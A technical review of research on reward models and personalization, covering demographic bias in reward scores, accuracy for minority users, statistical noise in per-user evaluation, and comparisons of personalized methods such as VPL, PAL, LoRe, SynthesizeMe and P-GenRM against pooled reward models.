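*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examines whose opinions reward models reflect. The main test used 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of American opinion, with answers broken down into 60 groups by traits such as age, income and religion. Seven open reward models scored every answer to each question. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages, as if the model were a population divided among the answers, and measured how closely they matched each group's actual answers, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

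How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. In a similar comparison with PRISM participants, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the models tended to match the same groups best, including people from the American South and people with less formal education. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67.

Part of this agreement could come from how the measure works. Suppose a model gives two answers almost the same score, so its percentages are about 50/50. On Elle's measure, its agreement is about 0.9 with a group that splits 60/40, but only about 0.6 with a group that splits 90/10. A model that scores the answers almost equally therefore appears to agree most with the groups that are most evenly split.

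A close match is also weak evidence of how well the model predicts a person's choice between two replies. Someone may reject the view on immigration that the model scores highest and still prefer the recipe it scores higher. Conversely, a model could match a group's overall split of opinion perfectly while being wrong about which members hold which view.

Elle also tested the models for stereotypes, which is closer to measuring how they score texts about certain groups. The results varied widely. On one set of sentences, two models gave the top score to the stereotype more often than to its opposite, while three others showed little preference among stereotypes, their opposites and irrelevant sentences. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

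### Simulated users with unusual tastes

Studies that measure accuracy for each user directly have mostly used simulated people. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, examined three datasets in which several users judge the same pairs of replies. They calculated how often a majority vote would predict each user's choices, and defined a minority user as someone whose choices the vote predicts less than half the time.

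| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which at least one user disagreed | Majority vote's accuracy for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 invented personas | 100% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 human annotators | 49% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 existing reward models, used as people | 87% | 33–93% |

Only one user qualified, a simulated person in Personal-LLM who agreed with the majority 33% of the time. A pooled reward model failed to capture this user's preferences. A model trained only on this user's choices captured them, and a personalized model that also learned from the other users captured them only partly.

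The human annotators, who compared summaries of Reddit posts, were much more alike. But Dong and colleagues selected only the five people who had provided the most labels, and a sample that small could easily include no one with a preference that one user in twenty holds.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, built larger populations in which 15% of users were in the minority. In their version of Personal-LLM, the minority had the least common preferences. In the other dataset, DSP, the minority consisted of three tastes, each held by 5% of users. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary pooled reward model.

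| Dataset | All users | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | 83.2% | 87.9% | 56.7% |
| DSP | 71.7% | 78.8% | 31.5% |

Giving the model information about each user did not always help. In Personal-LLM, one personalized method was 88.8% accurate for the majority but only 34.0% accurate for the minority, far below the pooled model. Another was 89.3% accurate for the majority and 70.3% for the minority.

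Zhao and colleagues improved on the second method by training a specialist reward model for each group, then training a single personalized model to reproduce the relevant specialist's score gaps. This raised accuracy to 91.1% for the majority and 75.0% for the minority, so better predictions for one group did not have to mean worse predictions for the other. The method needs group labels during training but not when the model is in use.

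These experiments show how badly a model can predict a minority's choices while its average still looks good. They cannot show how many real people are predicted this badly, because the researchers chose the minority's size and tastes. Simulated users in Personal-LLM also never contradict themselves, so every error reflects a stable preference that the model missed, whereas some errors with real users are just label noise.

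### Differences between real users

Few published studies break down accuracy by users' country, age, language or politics. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) comes closest, but it reports how much each trait contributed to performance rather than the accuracy for each group.

Researchers trained a small reward model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM, and did the same with the English-language part of Community Alignment. They left each user out of five of the 25 runs, so for each comparison they could measure how well the model did with and without that user's choices in its training data. On users left out of training, its accuracy was about 63% in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment.

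A second model estimated performance on each comparison from features of the two replies and traits of the user. The researchers used SHAP values, which divide each estimate among these inputs, to see which mattered. The values below are average contributions to performance on held-out users. They show relative importance and are not percentage points of accuracy.

| Feature | PRISM | Community Alignment |
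|---|---|---|
| All user traits together | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity of the replies | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Which assistants wrote the replies | 0.44 | Same assistant throughout |

In PRISM, user traits mattered much less than the replies. In Community Alignment, user traits mattered more than any other set of features, mainly because the reward model did worse on people with at most a secondary education. Education level contributed 0.31, compared with about 0.05 for country and 0.03 or less for each political category.

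The model's poor predictions for less educated users may be due to when they were recruited rather than to their education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in English proficiency or the topics they discussed. The main difference was that almost all of them joined in a second wave of recruitment, which was meant to bring in more people with less education. Less educated people from the first wave made up only about 2% of users, too few to separate the effect of education from that of recruitment.

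People in the second wave may have had different tastes, worked under different conditions or chosen less carefully. Careless choices would fit the results quite well, because a reward model can memorize random choices in its training data but cannot predict new ones. The model improved more for this group than for others when their choices were in the training data.

When Verhoeven and colleagues used only user traits to estimate performance on held-out users, the traits explained 14% of the variation in PRISM and 3% in Community Alignment. The SHAP values suggest the opposite, so they are only a rough guide to how much user traits matter.

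Some of the clearest differences in accuracy were related to what people chose, regardless of who they were. The reward models were less accurate on unseen comparisons when the person had chosen the shorter or simpler reply. In PRISM, they were also less accurate when the person preferred a refusal or a reply in a language other than English. Users who like brief or cautious answers may therefore be among those a reward model serves worst, even if they don't share a country, age or political views.

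Averages can also hide differences between groups when LLMs act as judges. Researchers sometimes tell a judge which demographic group a person belongs to, hoping that it will judge as that group would. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), this had little effect on average. But it moved the judges closer to some groups' views and further from the views of others, often groups already disadvantaged by known biases in language models.

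### How much variation chance produces

An evaluator might hope to avoid the problem of choosing groups by calculating accuracy for each person. The trouble is that most datasets contain too few choices per person. Suppose a reward model is 63% accurate for every user, and the evaluator has 15 held-out comparisons from each. The standard error of one person's measured accuracy is:

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 15) = 0.125, or 12.5 points

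Here the model is equally likely to be right for every user, but by chance it will get fewer than half of the comparisons right for about 15% of them. The worst-scoring tenth will have an average accuracy of 41%, which is lower than the 45% in the opening example, where the model really did predict a tenth of users badly.

Summary measures of the spread have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of users' accuracies divided by their mean. In this example, chance alone would produce a value of 12.5/63, or 0.20, slightly more than the 0.19 they found for the pooled model on Personal-LLM. Their finding that accuracy was higher for users with more common preferences is better evidence, because chance errors should not fall mainly on people with rare tastes.

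The standard error is larger still when several comparisons come from the same turn of a conversation. A participant in PRISM who rates four replies produces up to six pairs, and an annotator in Community Alignment who picks the best of four produces three. These pairs share replies, so the model tends to get them right or wrong together. With 15 pairs from five best-of-four choices, the standard error could range from 12.5 points, if the pairs are independent, to 21.6 points, if the model always gets the three pairs from each choice all right or all wrong.

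Combining users into groups reduces the error, but picking out the worst group brings some of it back. If 20 groups each have 150 independent comparisons and a true accuracy of 63%, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 7 points too low on average. An evaluator who tries many ways of dividing the users will find groups that look even worse, so the evaluator should choose the groups before looking at the results.

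Chance could also explain much of the variation between groups in one of the few results for real people. *P-GenRM* (2026) introduces a personalized reward model and sorts PRISM participants into groups with similar preferences, some much larger than others. The model's accuracy was 65.3% over all comparisons and 65.2% when every group counted equally, so it did not do noticeably worse on small groups. The standard deviation of accuracy between groups was 4.0 points, about what chance would produce if each group had 140 independent comparisons.

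This is some evidence against large hidden gaps, at least for that model. But a group's average can still hide individuals who are predicted badly.

Verhoeven and colleagues report that their estimates of memorization varied much more within users than between them. The same pattern can appear even when the model predicts some users badly. In the opening example, differences between users account for only 1.5% of the variation in whether a prediction is right, even though the model does worse than guessing for a tenth of them.

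### Testing whether the errors repeat

A better test checks whether the model makes unusually many errors about the same people on new comparisons. The evaluator splits each user's held-out choices into two sets, keeping every conversation whole so that related pairs don't end up in both. The evaluator then identifies the users with the lowest accuracy on the first set and checks whether their accuracy is also low on the second.

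This table compares two imaginary populations, each with an average accuracy of 63% and 15 independent comparisons per user in each set:

| | Same accuracy for everyone | 45% for a tenth, 65% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of measured accuracy | 12.5 points | 13.7 points |
| Worst-scoring tenth on the first set | 41% | 37% |
| The same people on the second set | 63% | 55% |
| Correlation between users' accuracies on the two sets | 0 | 0.19 |

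The two populations look much the same on the first set alone. On the second set, the apparent gap disappears completely if it was due to chance, but only partly if some users really are harder to predict. Even if some are, about half of the people in the worst-scoring tenth scored badly only by chance. Their presence raises the group's accuracy on the second set from 45% to 55%.

The correlation of 0.19 is small, but it is easy to detect with 1,000 users, because chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.06. An evaluator can therefore show that a model consistently predicts some people badly without being able to say with confidence who they are. Identifying them takes far more data from each person. Reducing the standard error for one person to 5 points requires about 93 independent comparisons, and the median PRISM participant made only 19 choices.

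Community Alignment suits this test better than PRISM. According to Zhang and colleagues, its median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so each half would contain about 13 conversations instead of three. Most Chatbot Arena voters cast too few votes for the test to work.

If the errors do repeat, the evaluator still has to find out why. Some people might ask harder questions or see more closely matched replies. Community Alignment's shared prompts can help rule out these explanations. Others might consistently choose carelessly, which a retest could reveal.

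But carelessness can't explain every result. If someone clicks at random, the model will be right about half the time. When its accuracy for a group stays well below 50% on new comparisons, as it did for the DSP minority, people in that group must tend to choose the replies that the model scores lower.

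## How do personalized reward models use information about a user?

To predict someone who consistently chooses the replies that a pooled reward model scores lower, a model has to be able to put the same two replies in a different order for that person. A personalized reward model does this by making the score r depend on the user, u, as well as the reply. The rest of the Bradley–Terry formula stays the same:

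P(user u prefers A to B) = σ(r(A, u) − r(B, u))

u can be a list of numbers, a written description or a set of past choices. The methods below differ mainly in which of these they use and how much information a new user has to supply.

### A separate model for each person

The simplest method is to train an ordinary reward model on only one person's choices. Such a model can learn any taste, but Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) say in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that this requires thousands of labels per person, as well as training and storing a separate model for each.

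Some paid annotators do label that much. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used data from 40 workers who had compared an average of about 4,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries each. PRISM participants supplied far fewer comparisons.

Most methods learn from many people how replies can differ, and learn from the individual only which of those differences that person likes. The part of the model specific to each person has to stay small. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too much capacity may in effect become a separate model for each rater.

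### A code inferred from past choices

In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), a neural network converts a user's past choices into a short list of numbers called a latent code. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one group of users who prefer detailed replies and another who prefer concise ones. A few choices should be enough to show which group a user belongs to, even if nobody has defined the groups.

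VPL trains two networks together. The first, the encoder, reads several comparisons by the same person, including which reply they chose, and produces a probability distribution over possible codes. The second is a reward model that takes a code z drawn from this distribution, along with the reply, and produces a score. Training minimizes the average of:

Loss = −log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + penalty

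The penalty grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from a fixed standard distribution. This makes the encoder less likely to give each training user an arbitrary code, which would be useless for new users. Drawing codes at random also forces the reward model to give sensible scores for codes between those of training users.

When a new user supplies a few comparisons, VPL's encoder turns them into a code for that user without further training. VPL doesn't require the user's age or nationality. The encoder produces a distribution over possible codes, and a wider distribution means more uncertainty about the user, so a developer can choose the next question to reduce that uncertainty.

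If the code does little to improve predictions early in training, the encoder can avoid the penalty by giving every user the same distribution. The reward model then learns to ignore the code and, like a pooled model, predicts the same rewards for everyone. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this collapse as a failure mode on complex text and changes both the encoder and the training to prevent it.

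### Mixtures of typical users

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from the idea that every user has an ideal reply and prefers whatever comes closest to it:

r(y, u) = −(distance between reply y and user u's ideal point)²

Finding each user's ideal point from scratch would take too many labels, so PAL learns a small number of prototype users from everyone's choices. It treats each real user's ideal point as a weighted average of the prototypes' ideal points, with weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1.

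Suppose users judge replies only by length, on a scale from 0 to 10, and there are two prototypes, at 0 and 10. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal length of 3, so a reply of length 2 scores −1 and a reply of length 8 scores −25. A user with the opposite weights has an ideal length of 7, and the two scores swap. A user with equal weights prefers a medium reply to a very short or very long one. A score that only rises or only falls with length could not represent that preference.

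PAL measures distance in a space that a neural network learns, so the dimensions have no obvious names. A second version of PAL lets a user's preferences vary with the prompt, since someone may want a long story but a short definition.

For a new user, the developer keeps the space and the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights. Before the user has made any choices, the developer can start from the average of the existing users. In a test on Reddit summaries, 20 comparisons were enough for PAL to predict new users' choices about as well as those of users in its training data. But this was an easy case, because the labels came from a constructed rule. A majority of users always preferred the longer summary, and a minority always preferred the shorter one. With two prototypes, the weights amount to a single number, and one consistent choice is nearly enough to show which group a user is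 in. Subtler preferences would probably take more comparisons to learn.

### Shared components with personal weights

Several research teams have proposed nearly the same formula, in which a user's score is a weighted sum of components that all users share:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀVw_u

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and e(x, y) is a list of numbers (4,096 in LoRe) that an existing reward model computes just before its final score. V is a table of numbers that converts this list into one score per component, and w_u contains the user's weight for each component.

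Suppose there are two components, one rewarding concrete steps and the other encouragement. For the career question, reply A is all concrete steps and reply B is all encouragement:

| | Concrete steps | Encouragement | User 1's score (weights 0.75 and 0.25) | User 2's score (weights 0.25 and 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply B | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The gap is 1 for the first user and −1 for the second, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the first user picks A and a 27% chance that the second does. The users share V and differ only in two weights.

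LoRe, short for Low-Rank Reward Modeling, requires every user's weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. With two components this causes no trouble here, but suppose the model had only the first. The single weight would have to be 1 for everybody, and everybody would prefer A. Dropping the rule about the sum would not help, because the gap would be:

w × (2 − 0) = 2w

This is positive for every positive w. A larger weight raises the model's predicted probability that the user picks A, but the model predicts B only if the weight is negative, such as −0.5.

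LoRe can avoid this by learning a second component that is the opposite of the first. Reply A then scores 2 and −2 on the two components, while B scores 0 on both. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, A's total minus B's is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, the gap needed for user 2. But if one reply scores higher than another on every component, LoRe must predict that every user prefers it, however many components there are.

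Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated the difference with 60 simulated users whose tastes often conflicted. LoRe's accuracy was 50.9% with one component, about the same as guessing, and 88.8% with two. A version that allows negative weights reached 89.0% with one component. The other two methods in this family, Shenfeld and colleagues' Personalization via Reward Factorization (PReF) and Barreto and colleagues' reward features, also allow negative weights.

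#### Learning the components

Developers need comparisons labeled with an anonymous ID for each person, and they fit V and everyone's weights together. This is harder than training an ordinary reward model because the components and weights are both unknown and are multiplied together, so a bad starting point can lead training to a poor solution. To find a better starting point, PReF arranges the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. It extracts the table's main patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a large table with a few components, and then refines the result with Bradley–Terry training. The table is informative only if several users have judged the same pairs.

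The components rarely have a clear meaning. Doubling every component score and halving every weight would leave all predictions unchanged, and so would many ways of mixing the components together. A real model would therefore not provide labels like "concrete steps" and "encouragement" in the example.

Training with user IDs matters even though all users share the same components. Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights to the internal features of a pooled reward model trained without IDs. Each of their simulated users liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs. The personal weights made the pooled model no more accurate. A likely reason is that if half of all users like long replies and half dislike them, their labels cancel out, so training does little to make a pooled model track length.

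#### Fitting a new user's weights

After training, developers freeze V and fit only the new user's weights. Barreto and colleagues found that 30 comparisons were enough for their simulated users. Bose and colleagues used nine comparisons from each simulated user and about four from each PRISM participant, but an error in their data-preparation code affected their published accuracies.

PReF gives each new user 10 to 20 questions, choosing each one based on the answers so far. It looks for the pair of replies whose predicted gap varies most across the weights still consistent with those answers. Suppose either user's weights in the table above are still possible. Asking about replies A and B would be very informative, because the predicted gap could be anything from 1 to −1. Comparing a reply that scores 2 on both components with one that scores 0 on both wouldn't help, because the gap is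 2 under either set of weights. Once PReF finds the most informative difference in component scores, it uses a language model to generate two replies that differ in roughly that way.

The fit also needs a default for users who have answered few questions. PReF penalizes large weights, so before the first answer all weights are zero and the model has no opinion. Eldagla and colleagues instead split the weights into two parts in a method called Reward Basis Decomposition:

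w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The first part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δ_u is the individual's departure from it. Because δ_u is penalized, the model assumes a new user has the population's tastes and moves away from that assumption only as the user's choices provide evidence. Setting every δ_u to zero gives a pooled model, so researchers can measure how much the personal part adds.

### Descriptions in words

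A language model can also take a plain-text description of the user as input. Working out what to write in that description is hard, because a choice doesn't show the reason for it. A user who picked reply A might have liked its advice, its tone or its shorter length.

SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues introduced along with PersonalRewardBench, guesses at reasons and keeps those that help to predict the user's other choices. It typically has 5 to 15 comparisons from each person, and sets some of them aside for checking. The method has three steps:

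1. An LLM sees a prompt and two replies, but not the user's choice. It explains which reply this user might prefer and why, then makes a prediction. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It repeats this ten times with different random selections of comparisons, and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the LLM to predict the choices set aside.
2. The LLM turns the surviving explanations into a persona, a short description of the user.
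3. With the persona in its instructions, the LLM explains the user's choices again. After ten more attempts, the method keeps the most useful set of worked examples.

An LLM judge then receives the persona and examples whenever it compares two new replies for this user. Ryan and colleagues also added the persona and examples to the input of reward models they fine-tuned.

The check in the first step is weak when there are few choices to check against. Suppose all ten sets of explanations are worthless, and each predicts five choices by guessing. The chance that at least one set gets four or more right is:

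1 − (26/32)¹⁰ = 0.87

The winning set can therefore look convincing by luck, and the persona will repeat its mistakes.

Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona strongly matched what a PRISM participant had said they wanted from a language model. Personas written by the largest Llama model matched the right participant 56.1% of the time and a random participant 46–47% of the time. The personas contain some information about the individual, but much of what they describe could apply to almost anyone. Among personas for Chatbot Arena users, 93 fitted the theme of "analytical depth" and 8 fitted "humor and playfulness".

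#### Training a model to write the description

Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS) trains the writer of the description instead of filtering what it writes. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025), one language model, the summarizer, reads a user's past conversations and writes a summary z. A reward model then scores two replies with the summary in its input. The summarizer's reward is:

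log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z))

If the reward model uses one summary and scores the chosen reply 0.2 above the rejected one, the summarizer receives a reward of −0.60. A summary that widens the gap to 1.5 earns −0.20, so training makes summaries like the second more likely. PLUS alternates between training the summarizer with the reward model fixed and training the reward model on the new summaries.

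Nam and colleagues argue that an untrained summarizer tends to record what a user talked about, but the reward model needs information about what kind of conversation the user likes. They also tried giving the reward model the user's past choices instead of a summary, which worked less well, especially when the topic changed.

VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe all need a new user's choices between replies. PLUS can work from the user's ordinary past conversations without any such choices, although it still needs recorded choices for training. That would make PLUS easier to use in a chat service, where most conversations don't include them.

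Users can read and correct a written summary, but not a latent code. But the summarizer's reward depends only on how well the reward model predicts choices, so a summary could earn a high reward by mentioning a stereotype that predicts the user's choices, even if the user would reject it as a description of themselves.

### A new scoring rubric for each question

The reward model in *P-GenRM* generates a new description of the user for every question, because a fixed persona or set of weights can miss changes in what someone wants. For example, the same person may want a brief answer while driving and a more expressive one in casual conversation.

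The model takes the current question, the candidate replies, a random selection of the user's past choices, and any preferences the user has stated. It first infers what the user probably wants in this situation. From that it derives a list of weighted criteria, scores each reply on every criterion, and combines the scores into a total. This resembles the weighted sum in LoRe, except that the components are expressed in words and can change from one question to the next.

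P-GenRM's developers trained it in three stages:

- They had OpenAI's o3 model write example evaluations, filtered them, and fine-tuned a smaller model to imitate the rest.
- They used reinforcement learning to improve its evaluations when it could see only past choices. It earned 1 point for scoring the user's chosen reply higher, and up to half a point if an LLM judge found that its evaluation covered the user's stated preferences. When the dataset had no stated preferences, the judge used synthetic ones.
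- They gave it a growing share of difficult comparisons and rewarded only correct predictions.

The second stage trains the model to infer a new user's unstated preferences, but the user still has to supply some past choices.

#### Borrowing from similar users

A rubric based on a few choices may be wrong, so P-GenRM can write several for the same user and average the scores. It can also score the replies as similar users would. To find these users, the developers convert each description of a user's preferences into a list of numbers and group the lists around 50 prototypes. They then adjust the prototypes to help predict the choices of the people in each group. P-GenRM assigns a new user to the group with the nearest prototype and picks the most similar people in it.

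The model scores each reply by adding its average score under the user's own rubrics to its average score under the similar users' rubrics. Suppose the user's own rubrics give reply A an average of 7 and reply B an average of 6, while the similar users' rubrics give A 5 and B 8. The totals are 12 for A and 14 for B, so the model predicts that the user will choose B. The two averages count equally however many rubrics go into each, so the similar users' rubrics can easily outweigh the user's own.

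Borrowing rubrics from similar users helped only in moderation. The best results came from combining 16 of the user's own rubrics with 8 from similar users. With 16 of each, accuracy was lower than with a single rubric for the user alone. Using only similar users' rubrics lowered accuracy on PRISM from 65.3% to 57.7%.

### Correcting for generous and strict raters

People use rating scales such as PRISM's differently. One person gives a decent reply 80 out of 100 and another gives it 50. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, leaves the reward model unchanged and learns how to convert its scores into each person's ratings:

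Predicted rating = α_u × r(x, y) + β_u

The offset β_u captures how generous the person is, and the slope α_u captures how far apart they place good and bad replies. A straight-line fit to a person's past ratings would give both numbers, but with few ratings the estimates are unreliable. PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage) therefore pulls each estimate towards the population average. For the offset:

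Estimate = ω × (person's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (population average)

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is the variance of the true offsets between people, and V is the variance of the error in this person's own estimate. If people differ a lot or the person has given many ratings, ω is close to 1 and the formula mostly trusts the individual. If people are much alike or the ratings are few, it mostly trusts the average.

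Suppose the average offset is 60, with a standard deviation of 10 between people, so τ² is 100. Someone's own ratings suggest an offset of 80, and their ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20, so V is 400 divided by the number of ratings:

| Number of ratings | V | ω | Estimated offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.20 | 64.0 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.56 | 71.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.83 | 76.7 |

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants by predicting ratings that were not used to fit the participants' slopes and offsets. The error below is the root-mean-square error on PRISM's 100-point scale.

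| Conversion from score to rating | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Same slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Each person's own fit, no shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from knowing how generously each person rates. Shrinking only the offsets, which capture this generosity, reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from the offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they contained no information about the replies.

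PEBS beats the common conversion once a new user has supplied about five ratings. With around three it does worse, and a fit without shrinkage needs about 20 to match the common conversion. Demographics can't replace these ratings: of six traits, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically significant association with the fitted values, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

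Shrinkage can also hurt predictions for people with unusual tastes. PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of participants, and it pulls its estimates most strongly towards the average for those with few ratings, even if their tastes are far from average.

#### Why better ratings need not mean better predictions of choices

PEBS's 8.58% gain says little about which of two replies a person would choose. The difference between the predicted ratings of A and B is:

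(α_u × r(A) + β_u) − (α_u × r(B) + β_u) = α_u × (r(A) − r(B))

The offset cancels out of the difference between two predicted ratings, and multiplying by a positive slope can't change the sign of that difference. If the reward model scores A above B, the predicted rating of A is higher for every user with a positive slope. The model might predict ratings of 90 and 80 for a generous user and 50 and 40 for a strict one, but it predicts that both choose A. LoRe has the same limit with a single component.

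Raj proves this result and confirms it on PRISM, where pairwise accuracy was exactly 68.34% with both the common conversion and PEBS. One participant had a slightly negative slope, which would reverse that person's predictions, but this did not change the overall accuracy.

The slopes can still affect how confident a prediction is. The average Bradley–Terry loss fell by 5.7%, but the median change was near zero, so a minority of comparisons accounted for the improvement. Raj also relabeled comparisons using the adjusted scores, trained new language models on the relabeled data, and reports accuracy gains of 8.8 and 12.9 points for people left out of training. These gains are compatible with the proof because retraining on different labels can change which of two replies a model ranks higher, whereas rescaling its scores cannot.

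## Do personalized reward models predict real people better than one shared model?

Most personalized reward models have predicted real people's held-out choices about as accurately as a pooled model trained on similar data. The main exception is P-GenRM, which beat a pooled model by 2 to 5 points before its developers used extra computation. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) also describes the evidence as mixed, citing work in which models without personal information often matched or beat personalized ones.

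How much personalization appears to help depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a ready-made reward model predicts 60% of some users' choices, a shared model fine-tuned on those users' pooled earlier choices predicts 64%, and a personalized model fine-tuned on the same choices predicts 65%. The personalized model beats the ready-made one by 5 points, but 4 of those come from learning how people in this dataset generally choose, and only 1 comes from personalization. Tests with constructed preferences, such as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), can't show which model predicts real users better, because someone other than the user decides which reply is right.

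### Adding a user's past choices

Ryan and colleagues compared several kinds of user information on PersonalRewardBench, their selection of Arena and PRISM comparisons that divided LLM judges. These are the results for the largest Llama model:

| Scorer | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no user information | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with demographics | – | 53.9% |
| Judge with facts from the user's earlier conversations | 57.6% | 54.2% |
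| Judge with SynthesizeMe persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe examples of past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Judge with persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Pooled reward model | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Pooled reward model with persona | 72.2% | 64.0% |
| Pooled reward model with persona and examples | 72.2% | 63.4% |

SynthesizeMe's best result was 4.4 points above the next best prompt on Arena and 3.4 points above it on PRISM. With this model, the whole improvement came from the examples of past choices, and the persona alone gave slightly lower accuracy than no information. Across seven judges from other model families, the full method added an average of about 1 point on each dataset, but it made two Gemini 2.5 judges slightly worse on Arena.

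Past choices were more useful than demographics for the largest Llama model, but not for the smallest, which scored 55.0% on PRISM with demographics and at most 52.2% with SynthesizeMe. *P-GenRM* reports a related test of OpenAI's o3 on 15% of PRISM. Accuracy was 62.4% with no user information, 63.3% with demographics, and 64.0% with a persona inferred from past choices. It was 64.2% with participants' own written instructions for an ideal assistant, so asking people what they want may work about as well as inferring it. These differences are small for a sample of that size.

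More past choices from each user seemed to improve predictions. Ryan and colleagues found that the accuracy of the largest Llama judge on Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each extra choice, from 2 to 15. However, they could test 15 choices only on people who had made that many, so the set of users also changed as the number of choices increased.

If a judge predicts a user's choices better with examples of that user's past choices than with no examples, that is weak evidence of personalization. The examples show what the user likes, but they also show how people in the dataset tend to choose. Giving the judge another user's choices instead would help separate the two.

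The pooled reward models had already learned the general tendencies, and they beat the judges and three personalized reward models: VPL, PAL and Group Preference Optimization (GPO). GPO predicts a choice by comparing it with the user's earlier ones. The pooled models scored 68–71% on Arena and 62–64% on PRISM, while the personalized models scored 54–61% and 54–58%. The pooled models had an advantage in this comparison because their unfiltered training data included people who had made too few choices for the personalized methods to use.

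Adding SynthesizeMe's output to a pooled model's input is a fairer test. Ryan and colleagues tried this with three model sizes, two datasets and two versions of the output. Accuracy changed by between −2.5 and +1.4 points, averaging −0.3, and every difference was within the margin of error. On Arena, only 4,169 of the 23,025 training comparisons came with a persona, so the models had little opportunity to learn to use one. On PRISM, well over half of the comparisons came with one, but the results were no better.

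### The gains from P-GenRM

P-GenRM, which writes a new scoring rubric for each user and question, did better on the same benchmark. Its developers trained their own pooled models for comparison:

| Model | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| Pooled model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 72.1% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
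| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| P-GenRM with 24 rubrics | 75.9% | – | 68.1% | – |

8B and 70B are model sizes in billions of parameters. *P-GenRM* reports an average improvement of 2.3 points over the previous best methods. Averaging 16 of the user's own rubrics with 8 from similar users added another 3 points. Some of that extra gain may not come from personalization, since averaging several judgments can also improve a judge that isn't personalized.

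The PRISM results are more convincing because their standard errors are 0.6 to 0.8 points, compared with about 2 points on Arena. On PRISM, the smaller P-GenRM outperformed the pooled model by 2.0 points, and the larger P-GenRM outperformed it by 2.8.

P-GenRM uses information specific to the individual. On Arena, its accuracy was 73.6% with eight of the user's own rubrics and 66.9% with eight from similar users instead. The same swap also lowered accuracy on PRISM, as described earlier. If the user's past choices had revealed nothing specific to them, the swap should have made little difference.

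User histories may not explain all of P-GenRM's advantage over the pooled model. P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning before it scores a reply, and it was trained partly on evaluations written by o3, while the pooled model only outputs a number. Training P-GenRM the same way without user histories would show how much the histories add. The histories can also include choices from earlier turns, possibly in the same conversation, and these may reflect what the user wants from that conversation more than lasting tastes.

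Prompting o3 to infer a persona and criteria from the user's history raised its accuracy on PRISM from 56.3% to 63.9%. That is a large gain for an LLM judge, but it only brings o3 level with a pooled reward model that uses no information about the user.

### Comparisons using the same features

Two reward models can differ in accuracy because one starts from a better language model. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by giving most methods the same internal features from a Skywork reward model. They used data from 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 annotators of Reddit summaries, training on half of the people and treating the rest as new users. They used some of each new user's choices for personalization and the rest for testing. The table shows average accuracy over 20 random divisions of the users, with up to 150 training comparisons per Reddit annotator.

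| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made Skywork model | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Pooled reward model | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.6% |
| VPL | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.6% |
| Reward model with SynthesizeMe | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.3% |

None of the earlier personalized methods beat the pooled model on PRISM. Cai and colleagues' own method, Meta Reward Modeling, beat it by 0.5 points. Like LoRe, it scores replies with a weighted sum of shared components, but its training finds starting weights that are easy to improve with a few of a new user's choices. When the researchers fitted each user's weights without this step, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the pooled model.

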